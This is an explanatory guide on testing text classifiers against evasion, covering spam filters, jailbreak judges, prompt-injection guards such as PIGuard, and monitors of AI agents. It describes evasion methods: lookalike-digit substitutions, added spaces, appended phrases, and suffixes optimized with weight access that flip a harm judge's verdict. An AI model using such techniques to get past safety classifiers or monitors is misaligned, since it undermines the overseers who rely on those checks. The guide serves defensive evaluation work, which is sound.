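Suppose an operator makes 20 altered versions of each of 100 spam messages, and the filter misses 100 of the 2,000 versions, or 5%. If the misses are all 20 versions of five messages, an attacker can get only those five messages through. The miss rate is also 5% if the filter misses one version of every message, but then an attacker who can try all 20 versions can get all 100 messages through.

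Testing with random typos measures average accuracy, which is the right figure for customers who type badly. For attackers, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) uses a stricter measure that counts a message as correct only if the classifier is right on every allowed version of it. Trying every version is often impractical, so most tests use a search that tries some of them. *Robust Encodings* (2020) explains that accuracy against one search is not the same as accuracy over all allowed typos. The search may have missed a version that fools the classifier, which can make a filter look safer than it is.

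Random typos also tend to fall in words that matter little. *Adv-BERT* (2020) found that BERT was most sensitive to typos in informative words, which are the ones an attacker would target.

Untargeted changes to a message can appear to have little effect on a filter. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a DistilBERT classifier on text messages. It classified 98.75% of the 558 test messages correctly, caught 66 of the 71 spam messages and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. They then replaced some letters with similar-looking digits, added spaces and appended a polite closing phrase to a small set of the spam messages. Most of the spam scores barely changed, and the classifier did not reclassify any of the messages as harmless.

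In one case, replacing letters helped the classifier catch a spam message it had missed, raising the spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1. When Hummel and colleagues added a normalization step, the classifier missed the message again. This is only one example, but it shows why an operator should retest after improving the normalizer, even if the improvement looks obviously safe.

Differences in method may explain why these results differ from the evasion rates of 11.90% and 76.05% that Schulz and colleagues measured on two other DistilBERT filters. Schulz and colleagues used each filter's scores to choose which words to alter and how, while Hummel and colleagues fixed their changes in advance. The spam messages may also have contained several warning signs, such as a prize and a claim code, so damaging one word would have left the others intact.

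The number of messages matters too. If the test had included four caught messages and none had evaded the filter, the upper bound on the evasion rate would still be 53%. Hummel and colleagues' result shows that a few mild, preset changes had little effect on one classifier. They say it doesn't show that such classifiers are robust in general.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares weak and strong attacks on one classifier that decides whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Preset wrappers around the answer changed the classifier's verdict 3.4% of the time. Choosing among wrappers by the classifier's probability changed 1 of 15 verdicts (6.7%). Adding a short text optimized with access to the classifier's weights changed 21 of 30 (70%). The samples are small, but the increase to 70% is too large to be chance.

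An attacker can also gain a lot just by making more attempts. Khan and P tested 34 held-out attack texts against their cleaning program. The texts succeeded 18.3% of the time on average, but at least one of them worked on 84.2% of items.

Developers' own tests often miss attacks designed around a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports such attacks on 12 published defences. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

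An operator should test random typos and deliberately chosen changes separately, and never average the two results. The people choosing the changes should have the same access a real attacker would have, including the scores from any public copy of the filter or any similar filter. The report should state the number of attempts per text, because the same filter looks worse after 1,000 attempts than after ten.

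### How many alerts are real

Most messages to an ordinary service are harmless, so a small false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than the attacks do. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, and the filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It raises 90 true alerts and 99,900 × 0.01, or 999, false ones. The precision, or share of alerts that are real, is

90 / (90 + 999) = 0.083, or about 8%

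The table shows how precision changes with the number of attacks while the filter stays the same.

| Attacks per 100,000 messages | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

With 100 attacks, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision from 8% to 47%, while catching every attack instead of 90% would raise it only to 9%.

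Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than live traffic. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. One detector they tested had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of their DeBERTa filter would fall from 89.3% to 7.0% if one message in a thousand were an attack instead of one in ten.

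Precision also depends on the mix of harmless texts. When 2% of sessions were attacks, Abbasi and colleagues' detector had a precision of 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions that resembled attacks. Operators seldom know the true share of attacks, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) advises reporting precision for a range of plausible shares.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on how the service handles alerts. If it blocks every flagged message, it refuses 999 harmless ones. If it sends the 1,089 flagged messages to a slower check that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, about 86 true and 50 false alerts remain, and precision rises to 63%. The real figure would probably be lower, because harmless messages that the first filter wrongly flags are likely to be harder for the second check too.

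False alarms also add up when an agent needs several tool results for one task. With a 1% false-alarm rate and ten independent results, 9.6% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99^10) would get at least one alert. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold. If one flag stops a task, PIGuard would stop 59.8% of the tasks.

### A form for reporting results

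The examples continue the invented test of 1,000 pairs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Filter 2.1, tokenizer 0.19, normalizer 5, tested on December 1 |
| Threshold | 0.70, chosen on separate texts before the test |
| Kind of change | One added letter per word, in up to five words |
| How testers chose the changes | With the filter's scores, in up to 50 attempts per text |
| Originals caught | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
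| Evasion rate | 45 of 900 (5%, with a 95% interval of 3.8% to 6.6%) |
| Attacks still caught | 855 of 1,000 (85.5%) |
| Target still followed the text | 41 of the 45 that evaded the filter |
| Random typos, reported separately | 9 of 900 evaded the filter (1%) |
| Held-out kinds of change | 99 of 900 evaded the filter (11%) |
| False alarms, ordinary texts | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| False alarms, harmless texts that resemble attacks | 36 of 300 (12%) |
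| Alerts that are real, for unaltered attacks and ordinary harmless texts | 48% if 1 message in 100 is an attack, 8% if 1 in 1,000 is |
| Any result of zero | Number of attempts and the 95% upper bound |
| Repeat the test when | The model, tokenizer, normalizer, threshold or input format changes |
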